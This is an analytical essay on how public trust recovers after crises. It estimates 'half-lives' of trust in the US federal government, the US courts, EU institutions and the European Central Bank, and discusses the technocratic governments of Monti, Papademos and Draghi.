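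The simplest estimate of how fast support returns uses an assumed baseline and two polls taken after support has fallen. The gap at each date is the baseline minus that poll's result. The refill rate is the constant proportional rate at which the first gap would shrink to the second in the time between the polls. The half-life, which is the time it takes to close half the gap, can be calculated from that rate.

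In the longest American series, pollsters ask how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell 2025) lists more than a hundred polls with the share who answered "just about always" or "most of the time". In the National Election Study, an academic survey held every two years for decades, that share was 77% in 1964, 25% in 1980 and 44% in 1984. How fast trust recovered after 1980 depends on which earlier level counts as recovery.

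| Assumed baseline | Gap in 1980 | Gap in 1984 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77%, the level in 1964 | 52 points | 33 points | 6.1 years |
| 53%, the level in 1972 | 28 points | 9 points | 2.4 years |
| 45%, just above the level in 1984 | 20 points | 1 point | 11 months |

Researchers can estimate the baseline from the whole series instead of guessing it. They compare the level of trust in each survey with how much trust changes by the next survey. If trust returns to a baseline, it should tend to rise after low readings and fall after high ones. The baseline is the level at which the expected change is zero.

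For the 21 National Election Study surveys from 1964 to 2004, this method gives a baseline of 37% and a half-life of 3.7 years. The half-life is very uncertain, with a 95% range from under two years to about seventeen. It is also probably an underestimate, because a short series that wanders at random often seems to return to its own average. The Dickey–Fuller test, which allows for this, narrowly fails to rule out that trust has no baseline.

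The estimate also fails as a forecast. Starting from 46% in 2004, it predicts trust of 39% in 2012. The actual figure was 22%, and no poll since October 2008 has reached 30%. Either new disappointments lowered trust faster than it could recover, or the baseline fell.

Changes in the population can look like a falling baseline. Suppose that 60% of an older generation trust the government but only 30% of a younger one do, and that each year 2% of adults die and young people replace them. Average trust will fall by 0.6 points a year, or 6 points in a decade, without anyone changing their mind.

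Infrequent polls miss quick recoveries. If a shock has a half-life of six months, only a sixteenth of it will remain after two years, so a survey every two years could miss it entirely. The National Election Study found trust in government at 28% in late 1990 and 29% in late 1992, as if it had barely changed. But other pollsters found it at 45% to 47% in March 1991, just after the US-led victory in the Gulf War, and it had fallen to 23% by June 1992.

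A researcher who fills the gaps with other pollsters' results could easily mistake a difference between pollsters for a collapse or recovery in trust. Bell lists two polls from the same week of October 2008, one at 17% and the other at 31%. That 14-point difference is almost as large as the whole fall in trust after Watergate.

### Trust in the US government since 1958

When the National Election Study first asked about trust in the federal government in 1958, 73% of Americans said they trusted it. Trust peaked at 77% in 1964 and had dropped 24 points by 1972, as the Vietnam War escalated. It fell another 17 points by December 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and a further 11 by 1980, as the economy struggled.

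Trust has partially recovered several times. The rise to 44% in 1984 restored a little over a third of the loss since 1964. Trust then fell to 22% by 1994, but regained half of that loss by 1996 and the rest by 2000, while the economy was growing.

The September 11 attacks raised trust in the US government to its highest level since the early 1970s. Gallup found trust at 42% in July 2000 and 60% in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks. By June 2002 it had fallen back to 44%. A government that gains support at the start of a crisis may therefore have less than a year to use it.

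Whether Americans' trust in government recovered from Watergate depends on the baseline. Gallup (2002) found that 72% had confidence in the executive branch, the same as in May 1972, a month before the Watergate burglary. The National Election Study's measure was also slightly above its 1972 level by late 2002. But the September 11 attacks had helped, since confidence in the executive branch was only 63% just before them. Trust in the federal government was still 22 points below its 1964 level.

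Trust has since fallen further, through the Iraq War and the financial crisis of the late 2000s, and was 17% in September 2025. A May 2026 poll reported in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans don’t trust Trump* (2026) put it at 24%, but that poll used different wording and questioned only voters. It is not good evidence of a recovery, especially since *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in Gallup's polls for trust in all three branches of government.

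### Whether Americans lost faith in the system or in its leaders

In 1974 the political scientists Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin disagreed in the *American Political Science Review* about what falling trust in government meant. Miller's *Political Issues and Trust in Government* traced the decline to people on both the left and the right who were unhappy with policy on issues such as Vietnam and race. Neither party offered what they wanted, so an election could not easily satisfy them. Miller concluded that this discontent was turning into disaffection with the political system.

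Citrin replied that the trust questions mostly measured dislike of the people in office and a fashion for sounding cynical. Many people who gave distrustful answers were still proud of their form of government. He compared the public to baseball fans who boo a losing team but cheer again once it wins, and thought some successes and a few new leaders might be enough to raise trust. In Easton's terms, Citrin disagreed with Miller's view that the regime was losing support and thought only the authorities were.

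The partial recoveries fit Citrin's account, and so do the differences between the parties. Since the 1970s, supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than supporters of the other party have. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, trust rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans and fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats. AP-NORC (2026) found a similar reversal in trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, this trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

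But new leaders did not restore trust in the 1970s. Trust was 36% four months after President Nixon resigned, and 35% in April 1977, three months after Jimmy Carter took office. Citrin could answer that Presidents Ford and Carter had few successes.

Citrin's account less easily explains why people now distrust a government run by their own party. In 1964, 73% of Republicans trusted a government led by a Democrat, but in September 2025 only 26% trusted one led by a Republican. The people who call themselves Republicans have changed since 1964, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

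Gallup also asks Americans whether they trust the public's judgment on democratic decisions. In 1976, 86% did, according to *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026). Only about a third trusted the government in Washington that year, so most of those who distrusted it still had faith in self-government. By September 2026, trust in the public's judgment had fallen to 51%, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 1974. Miller's interpretation may fit the present better than it fitted the 1970s. But 67% of Americans still trust their local government and 55% their state government, so they have not turned against government in general.

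### Trust in the US courts

Gallup asks Americans how much trust and confidence they have in the judicial branch, "headed by the U.S. Supreme Court". The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" has been above two-thirds in most years since 1972. Gallup's *Americans Trust Judicial Branch Most, Legislative Least* (2012) reports that this share was highest in the late 1990s and was 67% in 2012. Trust in Congress had fallen from 67% to 34% over the previous decade, so the courts had not shared Congress's severe loss of trust.

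Trust in the judicial branch then fell to 53% in 2015 but had fully recovered, to 67%, by 2020. The next fall was larger, to 54% in September 2021 and 47% in September 2022. The 2022 figure was the first below half and, The Edge Markets reported, the lowest since Gallup began asking.

Only 7 of those 20 points were lost in the year of *Dobbs*. The other 13 had gone by September 2021, when the Court let a Texas ban on most abortions take effect. This supports Davis and Hitt's view that the Court's troubles began before *Dobbs*, although Gallup's question measures trust rather than loyalty.

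None of the lost trust has returned. Trust was 48% in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Americans' confidence in courts hits all-time low*, and it reached a new low in September 2026. *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less* (Lotz, 2026) reports that 54% had little or no trust in the judicial branch, so at most 46% trusted it. Among Democrats, trust had fallen from 58% in 2020 to 23%.

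With a baseline of 67% and the worked example's refill rate of a tenth of the remaining gap per quarter, trust should have climbed from 47% to about 63% in those four years. For trust to stay at 47%, the Court would have had to lose another 2 points every quarter. If the baseline had also fallen to about 47%, trust would have stayed there without new losses.

Public opinion of the Court's recent decisions should help decide between these explanations. Marquette Law School (2026) asked Americans in July about 13 rulings from the latest term, and majorities favored 11 of them. Support averaged 61%. A year earlier, majorities had favored all seven rulings in a Marquette survey (SSRS, 2025). Yet only 47% of Americans approved of the Court's job performance in July 2026. In September, approval was 43%, down from 54% in March 2025 (Conway, 2026). Gallup's September figure was 34%, one point above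 the record low it had found in July.

Popular rulings seem to have done little to raise the Court's standing among the people who liked them. About nine in ten Democrats favored the decisions that struck down President Trump's tariffs and upheld birthright citizenship, but only 22% of Democrats approved of the Court in July. Lack of publicity doesn't seem to explain this, since 40% of all adults had heard a lot about the birthright decision. Most Republicans opposed both rulings, and Gallup found that Republican approval of the Court fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026. Semafor suggests that the two rulings contributed to the drop.

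The pattern fits Mondak and Smithey's proposition that people react more strongly to rulings they dislike. It also fits the fatalism that Davis and Hitt describe among Democrats, who may regard a victory as an exception. If approval were a simple running tally, Democrats' approval should have risen noticeably after two such prominent wins.

But the rulings may have been less popular than Marquette's figures suggest. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at Harvard and the University of Texas in which majorities agreed with the Court in only six of 14 cases. On average, 48% agreed. That survey was done in the spring, before the Court had decided most of the cases, while Marquette asked about decisions already made. Most Americans also know few details of these cases, so small changes in wording can turn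 a narrow majority into a minority.

Older studies examined why support for the Court changes from year to year. Caldeira (1986) found a constant core of confidence and attributed the movement above it partly to political events and partly to the Court's own actions. Durr, Martin and Wolbrecht (2000), in *Ideological Divergence and Public Support for the Supreme Court*, found that support fell when the Court's decisions moved away from the public's ideological position. If they are right, support has no fixed baseline and will stay low until the Court or the public changes its views. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, 43% of Americans thought the Court was too conservative and 17% thought it was too liberal.

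### Europe after the Great Recession

The 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed lowered trust in institutions across much of Europe. Eurofound's *Trust in Europe bounces back with economic recovery* reports that by 2016 trust in national institutions had fully recovered in most of the European Union, but not in some of the countries the crisis hit hardest, notably Spain, Cyprus and Greece.

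The recovery took eight years at most, but it does not show that trust returns by itself. Economies were recovering too, and trust rose more in countries where people had become more satisfied with public services. We would expect the same pattern if trust were a running tally of how people judge government performance. The countries where trust stayed low had suffered more, so their slower recovery might reflect a larger initial loss, a lower refill rate or continuing hardship.

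Eurofound's measure also combines trust in the national government with trust in the legal system, the police and the media, so the combined figure could return to its old level while trust in the government remained lower. This is a real possibility. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2025), which combined surveys from around the world between 1958 and 2019, found that trust in parliaments and other representative institutions had declined in democracies, while trust in institutions such as the police had not.

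### Changes within individuals

A national average can recover even if the people who lost trust never regain it, and panel surveys can detect this. If people's trust fluctuates around a settled level, their answers this year should resemble their answers from ten years ago about as closely as those from two years ago. If each event changes their trust permanently, the resemblance should be weaker the further apart the surveys are.

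In *Stability and change in political trust*, Devine and Valgarðsson (2024) examined six panel studies and found that people's trust was largely stable over long periods. This suggests that most shifts in trust are temporary. If people already distrust an institution, though, their trust may return only to a low level.

*The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) uses a German panel with about 34,000 participants and 29 rounds of interviews between 2016 and 2024. Satisfaction with the government and the chancellor rose and fell sharply, while opposition to dictatorship and identification with Germany were much steadier, as Easton's theory predicts.

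The researchers then compared each person's answers with that person's usual answers. Someone who was unusually dissatisfied with the chancellor in one round tended to trust parliament slightly less than usual in the next. The effect in the other direction was about a quarter as strong. But almost every attitude they tested predicted later changes in the others, so a loss of support in one place can slow recovery elsewhere, and a gain can speed it up.

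Menzner and Schweizer also tested whether a record of satisfaction protects people's trust when they are later disappointed. It gave hardly any protection. When satisfaction with the chancellor fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), trust in parliament fell by 0.16 standard deviations among people whose satisfaction had been average over the previous three rounds, and by 0.15 among those whose satisfaction had been one standard deviation higher.

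This counts against the idea that people store up satisfaction for later use. It is weaker evidence against the idea that loyalty acts as a cushion, because the study measured the "reservoir" by past satisfaction, and someone can be loyal to a parliament without ever having liked the chancellor. The most diffuse attitudes may also be less steady than they appear, since Germans may be reluctant to tell an interviewer they would accept a dictatorship.

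### Recovery times compared

| Measure | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| US trust in the federal government | 77% to 25%, 1964–1980 | A little over a third of the loss by 1984, never complete |
| US trust in the federal government | 44% to 22%, 1984–1994 | Half by 1996, complete by 2000 |
| US trust in the federal government | 55% to 22%, 2002–2012 | None by 2025, when trust was 17% |
| US trust in the judicial branch | 67% to 53%, 2012–2015 | Complete by 2020 |
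| US trust in the judicial branch | 67% to 47%, 2020–2022 | None by 2026 |
| Trust in national institutions, most of the EU | After the 2008 crisis | Complete by 2016 |
| Trust in national institutions, Spain, Cyprus and Greece | After the 2008 crisis | Incomplete in 2016 |

The complete recoveries took roughly five to eight years. That is slow enough for losses from several crises in one decade to add up, but much faster than the generation or more expected if trust were nearly fixed. The figures probably overstate how much trust changes, because picking the highest and lowest polls after the fact also picks those with the largest sampling errors.

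None of the seven rows measures diffuse support. The closest measure in long-run polling is support for democracy itself, which Christopher Claassen estimated for 135 countries in *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?* (2020). He found that democracy was more likely to last where more people supported it, and that support was more firmly linked to the survival of existing democracies than to the creation of new ones.

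In a second 2020 article, *In the Mood for Democracy?*, Claassen found that support for democracy tends to rise when a country becomes less democratic and fall when it becomes more democratic. Lost support may therefore return because people see what they could lose, not simply because time has passed. But Claassen had to combine many different survey questions into one measure, and Menzner and Schweizer cite criticism that it captures only very abstract support. People who favor democracy in the abstract may still accept a leader who ignores a court.

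## The European Central Bank and other institutions in the same crises

Trust in an institution may fall during a crisis because people think it handled the crisis badly, or because they have become more distrustful of every institution. Comparing institutions that went through the same crisis helps to distinguish these explanations. Since 2008 the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission and Europe's national governments have all faced a financial crisis, a debt crisis, a pandemic and a surge in inflation, and the same survey has measured trust in all of them.

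The ECB sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. Its main task under the EU treaties is to keep prices stable, and it aims for inflation of 2% over the medium term. When inflation is too high, it raises interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and discourages spending. Higher rates help savers but hurt people with debts, and politicians facing an election would be tempted to delay them. Ehrmann cites the need for such unpopular measures as an important reason to make central banks independent. Unelected specialists therefore set the euro area's interest rates, and governments may not give them instructions.

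### Net trust since 1999

The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asks people in every EU country, usually twice a year, whether they tend to trust the ECB. In the bank's first decade, net trust (the percentage who tend to trust it minus the percentage who tend not to) stayed at about 20 to 30 points. It fell after the 2008 financial crisis and during the debt crisis that followed, when several euro countries needed rescue loans, and reached its lowest point, about −20, in spring 2014. *Citizens' attitudes towards the ECB, the euro and Economic and Monetary Union* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020) reports that by autumn 2019, 42% of people in the euro area trusted the bank and 44% did not, a net trust of −2.

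Net trust is now clearly positive again. In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), conducted in March and April, 53% of respondents trusted the ECB and 37% did not. Croatia and Bulgaria have adopted the euro since 2019, but their net trust was so close to the average that including them hardly affects the comparison.

| Net trust in the euro area | Before the 2008 crisis | Autumn 2019 | Spring 2026 |
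|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | About +20 to +30 | −2 | +16 |
| European Commission | Similar to the ECB | Positive | +11 |
| European Parliament | Slightly higher than the ECB | Positive | +17 |
| National governments | 20 to 40 points below the EU institutions | −25 | −26 |

Trust fell in all these institutions after 2008, so the ECB's actions cannot explain all of its decline. But Bergbauer and colleagues found that trust in the ECB fell further and recovered more slowly than trust in the others. The Commission and the Parliament had returned to positive net trust by 2017. Something specific to the ECB must explain the difference.

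Net trust in the ECB has risen by 18 points since 2019, while net trust in national governments has stayed about the same. In 2019 people in Austria, Germany and Luxembourg trusted their own government more than the ECB, but by 2026 this was true only in Luxembourg. The ECB may have benefited from a better opinion of the EU as a whole, since trust in the Commission across the EU reached an 18-year high of 52% in spring 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

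Ehrmann and colleagues point out that trust in the ECB was high from the outset, before it had much of a record. This is hard to explain if institutions build support by pleasing people. The ECB may have inherited goodwill from the EU or from national central banks such as Germany's Bundesbank, but that goodwill did not protect it in 2008, when it was ten years old. Gibson and colleagues found that satisfaction and loyalty were more closely linked for older courts, and the ECB may likewise have been too young to turn people's good opinion of it into loyalty.

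Some of the fall in net trust may have come from people who previously had no opinion. Suppose that 45% of people trust a central bank, 20% distrust it and 35% have no opinion, which gives a net trust of +25. A crisis puts the bank in the news, and 15% of the public move from having no opinion to distrusting it. Net trust falls to +10, although everyone who trusted the bank still does. Something like this happened to the ECB, as people became more aware of it during the crisis and more willing to give an opinion. But many people also stopped trusting it.

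### How fast trust came back

Ehrmann concludes that trust in central banks "is more easily lost than gained". The ECB lost about 45 points of net trust in roughly six years, then took twelve years to regain 36 of them.

As with trust in the US government, the half-life depends on the assumed baseline. The following estimates start from −20 in spring 2014.

| Assumed baseline | Half-life, using 2014 and 2019 | Half-life, using 2014 and 2026 |
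|---|---|---|
| +20 | 6.4 years | 3.6 years |
| +25 | 7.5 years | 5.2 years |
| +30 | 8.5 years | 6.5 years |

These half-lives are long compared with the twenty months in the worked example. At that faster rate, trust in the ECB would have recovered about nine-tenths of its loss by autumn 2019, but it had recovered less than half.

The refill model would have forecast net trust fairly well this time. With a baseline of +25 and the recovery rate from 2014 to 2019, it predicts about +10 in both autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The actual figures were +11 and +16. The five-point rise in six months also shows how much one survey can change the estimated half-life.

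But, as with trust in national institutions after the recession, the economy was recovering too. Unemployment in the euro area was 6.2% in March 2026, about half its peak in 2013.

The economy may also explain why trust falls faster than it recovers. Firms can lay off thousands of people in a few months, and it may take years for them all to find work again. If trust simply followed unemployment, it would also fall quickly and recover slowly. Ehrmann cites research by Klodiana Istrefi and Anamaria Piloiu, who found that trust takes longer to recover than economic growth does. This is some evidence that trust would recover slowly whatever the economy did, but not decisive evidence, because growth usually returns well before unemployment is back to normal.

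### Why trust in the ECB fell

Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2012), in *Explaining EU Citizens' Trust in the ECB in Normal and Crisis Times*, found that changes in the conditions that had gone together with high or low trust before the crisis could largely account for the fall in trust in the ECB up to 2010. The economy had deteriorated, and people had lost trust in European institutions generally. People also associated the ECB with commercial banks, and the severity of each country's banking problems explained a substantial share of the fall.

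People had always trusted the ECB less in bad times, and this crisis was severe. If that pattern explains the fall in trust, the crisis need not have changed how people judged the bank. The pattern fits a running tally better than a reservoir, because a reservoir of support should have limited the early losses of trust.

One of the three explanations is partly circular, because the ECB is itself a European institution and its decisions may have helped to cause the general loss of trust in European institutions. The period studied also ends four years before trust reached its lowest point, so it leaves out most of the debt crisis.

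*Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank* uses data on twelve euro countries from 1999 to 2012 and attributes the fall in trust during the crisis largely to rising unemployment. Trust fell most in the euro area's peripheral countries.

Ehrmann reviews other research with similar findings. Dirk Bursian and Sven Fürth found that trust in the ECB from 1999 to 2010 rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment and government debt. Once they controlled for these conditions, the gap between inflation and the ECB's target made no difference to trust. People also seem to judge the bank by their own country's economy. This is a problem for the ECB because it sets one interest rate for the whole euro area and cannot lower it just for Greece.

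Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov (2016) found in *Who Supports the ECB* that personal characteristics generally had a stronger influence on trust than economic conditions did. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two address different questions. Education may best predict which of two neighbors trusts the ECB, but a country's average level of education hardly changes in two years, so it cannot explain a sudden fall in trust. Farvaque and colleagues also found that actual inflation had no significant effect on trust.

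The countries that took rescue loans are a useful test of whether the ECB's own actions affected trust in it. The Commission and the ECB helped oversee the spending cuts and other loan conditions, while the European Parliament did not. If people in these countries simply distrusted the EU as a whole, they should distrust all three institutions about equally. The table shows net trust in spring 2026.

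| | ECB | European Commission | European Parliament | National government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | −42 | −38 | −11 | −56 |
| Cyprus | −2 | +3 | +18 | −33 |
| Spain | −1 | +4 | +9 | −28 |
| Ireland | +36 | +41 | +43 | +2 |
| Portugal | +66 | +60 | +61 | +11 |
| Whole euro area | +16 | +11 | +17 | −26 |

Greeks distrust the ECB and the Commission far more than they distrust the Parliament. Cypriots do too, but by a smaller margin. This suggests that some people still hold the ECB and the Commission responsible for what they did more than a decade ago. The pattern looks more like a lasting drop in support than a slow recovery.

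The Portuguese, however, also went through a rescue program, and they now trust the ECB more than they trust the Parliament. Harsh conditions therefore don't always do permanent damage. Greece had a much deeper and longer depression, and the two countries may have differed before the crisis, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap between them is due to the ECB.

All such comparisons may make the EU institutions look more alike than they are. The Eurobarometer asks about them one after another, and Bergbauer and colleagues warn that people without a clear view of each may give the same answer to all of them. That risk makes the Greek gap more convincing, since many Greeks evidently gave different answers for different institutions.

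### Support for the euro

Support for the euro held up much better than trust in the ECB. It stayed high even at the worst point of the crisis. In autumn 2019, 76% of people in the euro area supported the euro and 18% opposed it. The ECB (2025) reports record support of 83% in spring 2025. Support was 82% a year later, according to The Brussels Times' *Survey shows record support for EU membership as security threats grow* (2026).

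Bergbauer and colleagues grouped people by whether they supported the euro and whether they trusted the ECB. Before the crisis, the largest group, about 40% of the public, did both. From 2013 to 2016, the largest group supported the euro but distrusted the ECB.

This looks like the split Easton predicted, in which satisfaction falls while a deeper loyalty survives. *The reputation of the euro and the European Central Bank* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020) describes support for the euro as mainly based on values, unlike trust in the ECB.

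Support for the euro is not the same as support for the ECB, because people can want to keep the currency while distrusting the bank that manages it. To find out whether the ECB has diffuse support, researchers would need to ask people who dislike its work whether they would leave its powers alone, as they do for the US Supreme Court. For example, they could ask whether governments should be able to overrule the bank's decisions on interest rates. The Eurobarometer's questions about European institutions cover only whether people have heard of the ECB and whether they trust it.

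A defender of the reservoir theory could use Easton's other distinction, between the regime and the authorities, and treat the euro as part of the regime and the ECB as the authority in charge of it. This fits the facts better, but survey respondents were asked about the ECB as an institution, not about its current president, and an independent central bank is as much a part of the euro's rules as the currency is.

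Stable support for the euro also need not be diffuse. Bergbauer and colleagues accept that it partly reflects people's everyday experience of using the currency. During the debt crisis, many people in Greece or Spain had a more pressing reason to keep the euro, because a new national currency might have fallen sharply and reduced the value of their savings. Someone with no attachment to European unity could have supported the euro for that reason.

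Support for the euro and trust in the ECB were partly linked. The share of people who neither supported the euro nor trusted the ECB rose to almost 25% in 2014, then fell below 15% by spring 2018. Discontent with the bank may have spread to the currency, or hard times may have turned people against both. The Eurobarometer surveys different people each time, so its data cannot show which opinion changed first.

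The safest conclusion is that people judge the ECB and the euro separately. They can be angry with the bank without wanting to abandon the currency. This helps the euro, but it is little evidence of whether the ECB has its own reservoir of support.

### The inflation surge of 2021–23

In 2008 people blamed the ECB for problems that were mostly outside its main task of keeping prices stable, but the inflation surge after the pandemic was a failure at that task. In many rich countries, inflation reached levels not seen since the 1970s and 1980s. Central banks missed their targets by a wide margin after repeatedly forecasting lower inflation. Some had also led the public to expect that interest rates would stay low, and then raised them early.

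The Bank of England's standing fell sharply. It regularly asks people whether they are satisfied with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation. The percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied was 40 to 50 points in the early 2000s. It later fell, recovered only to between 20 and 30 points before the inflation surge, and was down to −20 by the third quarter of 2023.

Trust in the ECB, as measured by the Eurobarometer, hardly reacted to inflation. The British result may differ because the question there is about performance at a particular job, and so measures specific support, whereas the Eurobarometer question is about trust in general. But inflation may have lowered more than specific support. Trust did fall in the ECB's own monthly survey, in which people rate their trust in the bank from 0 to 10, and a Dutch survey found a substantial drop in trust in both the ECB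 and the Dutch central bank.

Inflation may affect trust in the ECB only when people notice it. Ehrmann cites work by Justine Guillochon and Saskia ter Ellen, who found that the effect starts once inflation passes a certain threshold. That would explain why Bursian and Fürth found no effect, since inflation stayed fairly close to the target in the years they studied. Even when people notice inflation, they may not blame the central bank, since most people in the Dutch survey thought that keeping prices stable was the government's job.

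The surge also provides some of the best evidence that trust can protect an institution. Consumers who trusted the ECB raised their expectations of long-term inflation much less than those who did not. If people expect high inflation to last, workers ask for higher wages and firms charge higher prices, and the central bank has to raise interest rates further to bring inflation down. Ehrmann thinks greater trust in central banks is one reason inflation was easier to bring down in the 2020s than in the 1970s and 1980s.

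Trust here means confidence that the bank will do its job, rather than loyalty to it whatever it does. People may also have trusted the ECB because they expected inflation to fall quickly. Still, an earlier Dutch study found that people who trusted the ECB more tended to have inflation expectations closer to its target, even after accounting for how much they knew about the bank's objectives.

A central bank could lose this kind of cushion just when it needs it. In an economic model by Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji, trust is the belief that the bank can keep inflation near its target. If trust is already low when a large shock hits, people lose more of it, which worsens the shock's effects. This resembles the earlier example of a court whose losses grow as its loyal public shrinks.

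### Unpopular decisions and bad results

The ECB's experience suggests that an institution doesn't use up support every time it makes an unpopular decision. Its steep rate rises in 2022 and 2023 made many mortgages more expensive when prices were already high, but its net trust was 18 points higher in spring 2026 than in late 2019. Trust may have dipped and recovered in between, but there is no sign of lasting damage. It even rose in early 2026, when the war with Iran had just pushed up energy prices and the ECB's staff expected inflation to rise above target again.

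Many Europeans resented the bank bailouts, but people whose own bank needed one during the financial crisis had more reason than most to welcome it. In the Netherlands, these people later reported more trust in the ECB than others did.

Some decisions seem to reduce trust by themselves. Ehrmann cites research by Maarten van Rooij and Jakob de Haan, who found that unconventional measures, such as buying large amounts of government debt when interest rates are already close to zero, tend to lower trust in central banks. People may distrust such measures because they are hard to understand. Ehrmann recommends explaining them, and an experiment with European consumers supports this advice. Telling people the ECB's inflation target made them more confident that the bank would keep prices stable, but the effect soon faded. When the researchers also explained the reasons for the target, the effect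 was larger and lasted longer.

Overall, the economy has affected trust in the ECB much more than the popularity of its decisions has. The evidence is limited because nobody can assign interest rates to countries at random, and because the ECB's decisions themselves affect unemployment. People may barely notice a decision at the time but lose trust in the bank two years later, when the decision puts them out of work. But they would then be reacting to the result, and the bank would have lost as much trust under a more popular policy with the same result.

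An institution can lose public support by trying to save it for later. A central bank that avoids an unpopular rate rise may please borrowers for a few months, but if high inflation then becomes permanent, it will probably lose far more trust than it would have lost by raising rates.

### Low trust and political pressure

Low trust can also expose a central bank to political pressure. Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher found in 2011 that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for lower interest rates when public trust in it was low, especially if their own country's economy was growing slowly. Attacking a central bank is less likely to annoy voters when they distrust it.

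A weak economy could explain part of this link, because it lowers trust in the ECB and also makes politicians want cheaper borrowing. But it is still plausible that low trust invites political pressure, and such pressure is common. Carola Binder studied 118 central banks in the 2010s and found that about one in ten came under political pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Strong legal independence did not prevent this pressure.

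A loss of trust can therefore lead to further loss. If a distrusted bank gives in to politicians and keeps interest rates too low, inflation may rise and people will have another reason to distrust it. If it resists, it may lose some support among the politicians' followers because of the public quarrel.

The ECB could still act after its net trust fell to −20. In January 2015, less than a year after that low point, it announced a large program of government bond purchases despite strong opposition in Germany. Governments can take away its independence only by changing the EU treaties, which every member state would have to approve. With that much legal protection, the ECB could have kept its powers even without a reserve of public support.

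## Emergency rule by experts: technocratic cabinets and pandemic lockdowns

Central banks have permanent powers over a narrow area of policy, but in an emergency experts may gain much wider powers for a short time. This can happen when unelected specialists form a government (a technocratic cabinet) or when elected politicians visibly defer to experts. Europe has recently tried both. Economists led Italy and Greece during the euro crisis, and in 2020 governments ordered people to stay at home, largely on the advice of epidemiologists.

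### Mario Monti's government in Italy

In November 2011 the interest rate on ten-year Italian government bonds rose above 7%, and investors feared that Italy would need a rescue loan. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, whose approval had fallen from over 60% to 24% according to openDemocracy, resigned. Italy's president replaced him with Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner who had not run for office. On November 18, as McDonnell recounts, every party in the Chamber of Deputies except the Northern League voted for the new government.

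Monti chose ministers from outside politics. Marangoni describes this as a temporary arrangement in which parties that could not form a majority delegated some of their power until they could govern again. In December the cabinet announced higher taxes, pension reforms and measures against tax evasion, and in January it proposed changes to employment law. Culpepper (2014), in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy*, points out that neither the parties nor large social groups actively supported the government. The parties voted for it in parliament while quarreling in public, which made it hard for voters to tell who was responsible for what.

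Monti remained fairly popular even when his austerity plan was not. In November 2012, a year after Monti took office, *The most popular technocrat in Europe* (Wojewoda 2012) reported that he had a higher trust rating than elected politicians. But the centrist coalition he led in the February 2013 election won only about a tenth of the vote. The anti-establishment Five Star Movement won about a quarter in its first national election, and Berlusconi's alliance came within half a percentage point of first place.

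Approval ratings and votes measure different things, so this may not mean that Monti's government had used up its support. A voter could approve of Monti as an emergency prime minister and still prefer a party that shared her views once the emergency seemed over. Monti also gave up some of his advantage over ordinary politicians when he ran for office.

It is also unclear from the result what Italians were rejecting. VoxEU describes three interpretations of the election. *The Economist* saw it as a test of voters' realism and advised them to choose Monti, while the economist Paul Krugman saw it as a test of austerity. The third is that Italians lacked confidence in political institutions. If so, the vote for the Five Star Movement may have had little to do with Monti, since distrust of the parties had helped bring him to power. Italia Innovation's *The State of Italian Democracy* links his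 government to later gains by the Five Star Movement and the League. But it also notes that these parties campaigned against austerity and his pension reform, which suggests that voters objected to his policies at least as much as to his lack of a mandate.

*Technocracy, Trust and Democracy* (Merler, 2019) used Monti's appointment as a natural experiment on satisfaction with democracy. A technocratic cabinet could lower satisfaction by giving citizens less say, or raise it because it may govern more effectively. Merler concluded that people's attitudes toward technocracy were more complex than the public debate assumed.

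Monti took office a few weeks before he announced any austerity measures, so people's first reactions reflect their views of expert rule more than of tax increases. But the appointment also removed an unpopular prime minister, so some Italians may have welcomed Berlusconi's departure rather than Monti's arrival.

### Separating expert rule from austerity

Greece appointed a technocratic prime minister in the same month as Italy. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank, had to secure a second rescue loan. Most of his ministers were party politicians, so his cabinet is a weaker test of expert rule than Monti's. At the election of May 2012, Greece's two main parties, which had both supported him, won 32% of the vote between them, down from 77% in 2009.

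Papademos cannot have caused most of that collapse, because he governed for only six months and an elected government had begun the spending cuts in 2010. Ireland had no period of expert rule, but Fianna Fáil, which governed when the Irish banks failed, similarly fell from 42% of the vote in 2007 to 17% in 2011. Severe economic crises evidently reduce support for governing parties whether or not experts are in office.

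Italy later had expert rule without austerity. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, became prime minister in February 2021 with the support of nearly all the large parties. He gave many of the most important ministries to technocrats and the rest to politicians, and he had European recovery funds to distribute. Russo, Sandri and Seddone (2022), in *Italy*, count the vaccination campaign and the national recovery plan among the country's successes in 2021.

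In a survey reported by Statista, 54% of Italians had a positive opinion of Draghi's new government, a figure that reflects their hopes for him rather than his record. His coalition broke up in July 2022, and Brothers of Italy, the only large party that had stayed out of it, won the September election with 26% of the vote, up from 4% in 2018. The party may have benefited from being the main opposition to an expert-led government. But more than half of its rise came before Draghi took office, when polls already put it at about 17%.

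Comparing countries with and without technocratic cabinets can also exaggerate the harm they do. Pastorella examined more than 25 such cabinets and concluded that they were symptoms of the decline of party democracy. If parties turn to experts when the public already distrusts politicians, trust will be low under technocratic cabinets even if the cabinets do nothing to reduce it.

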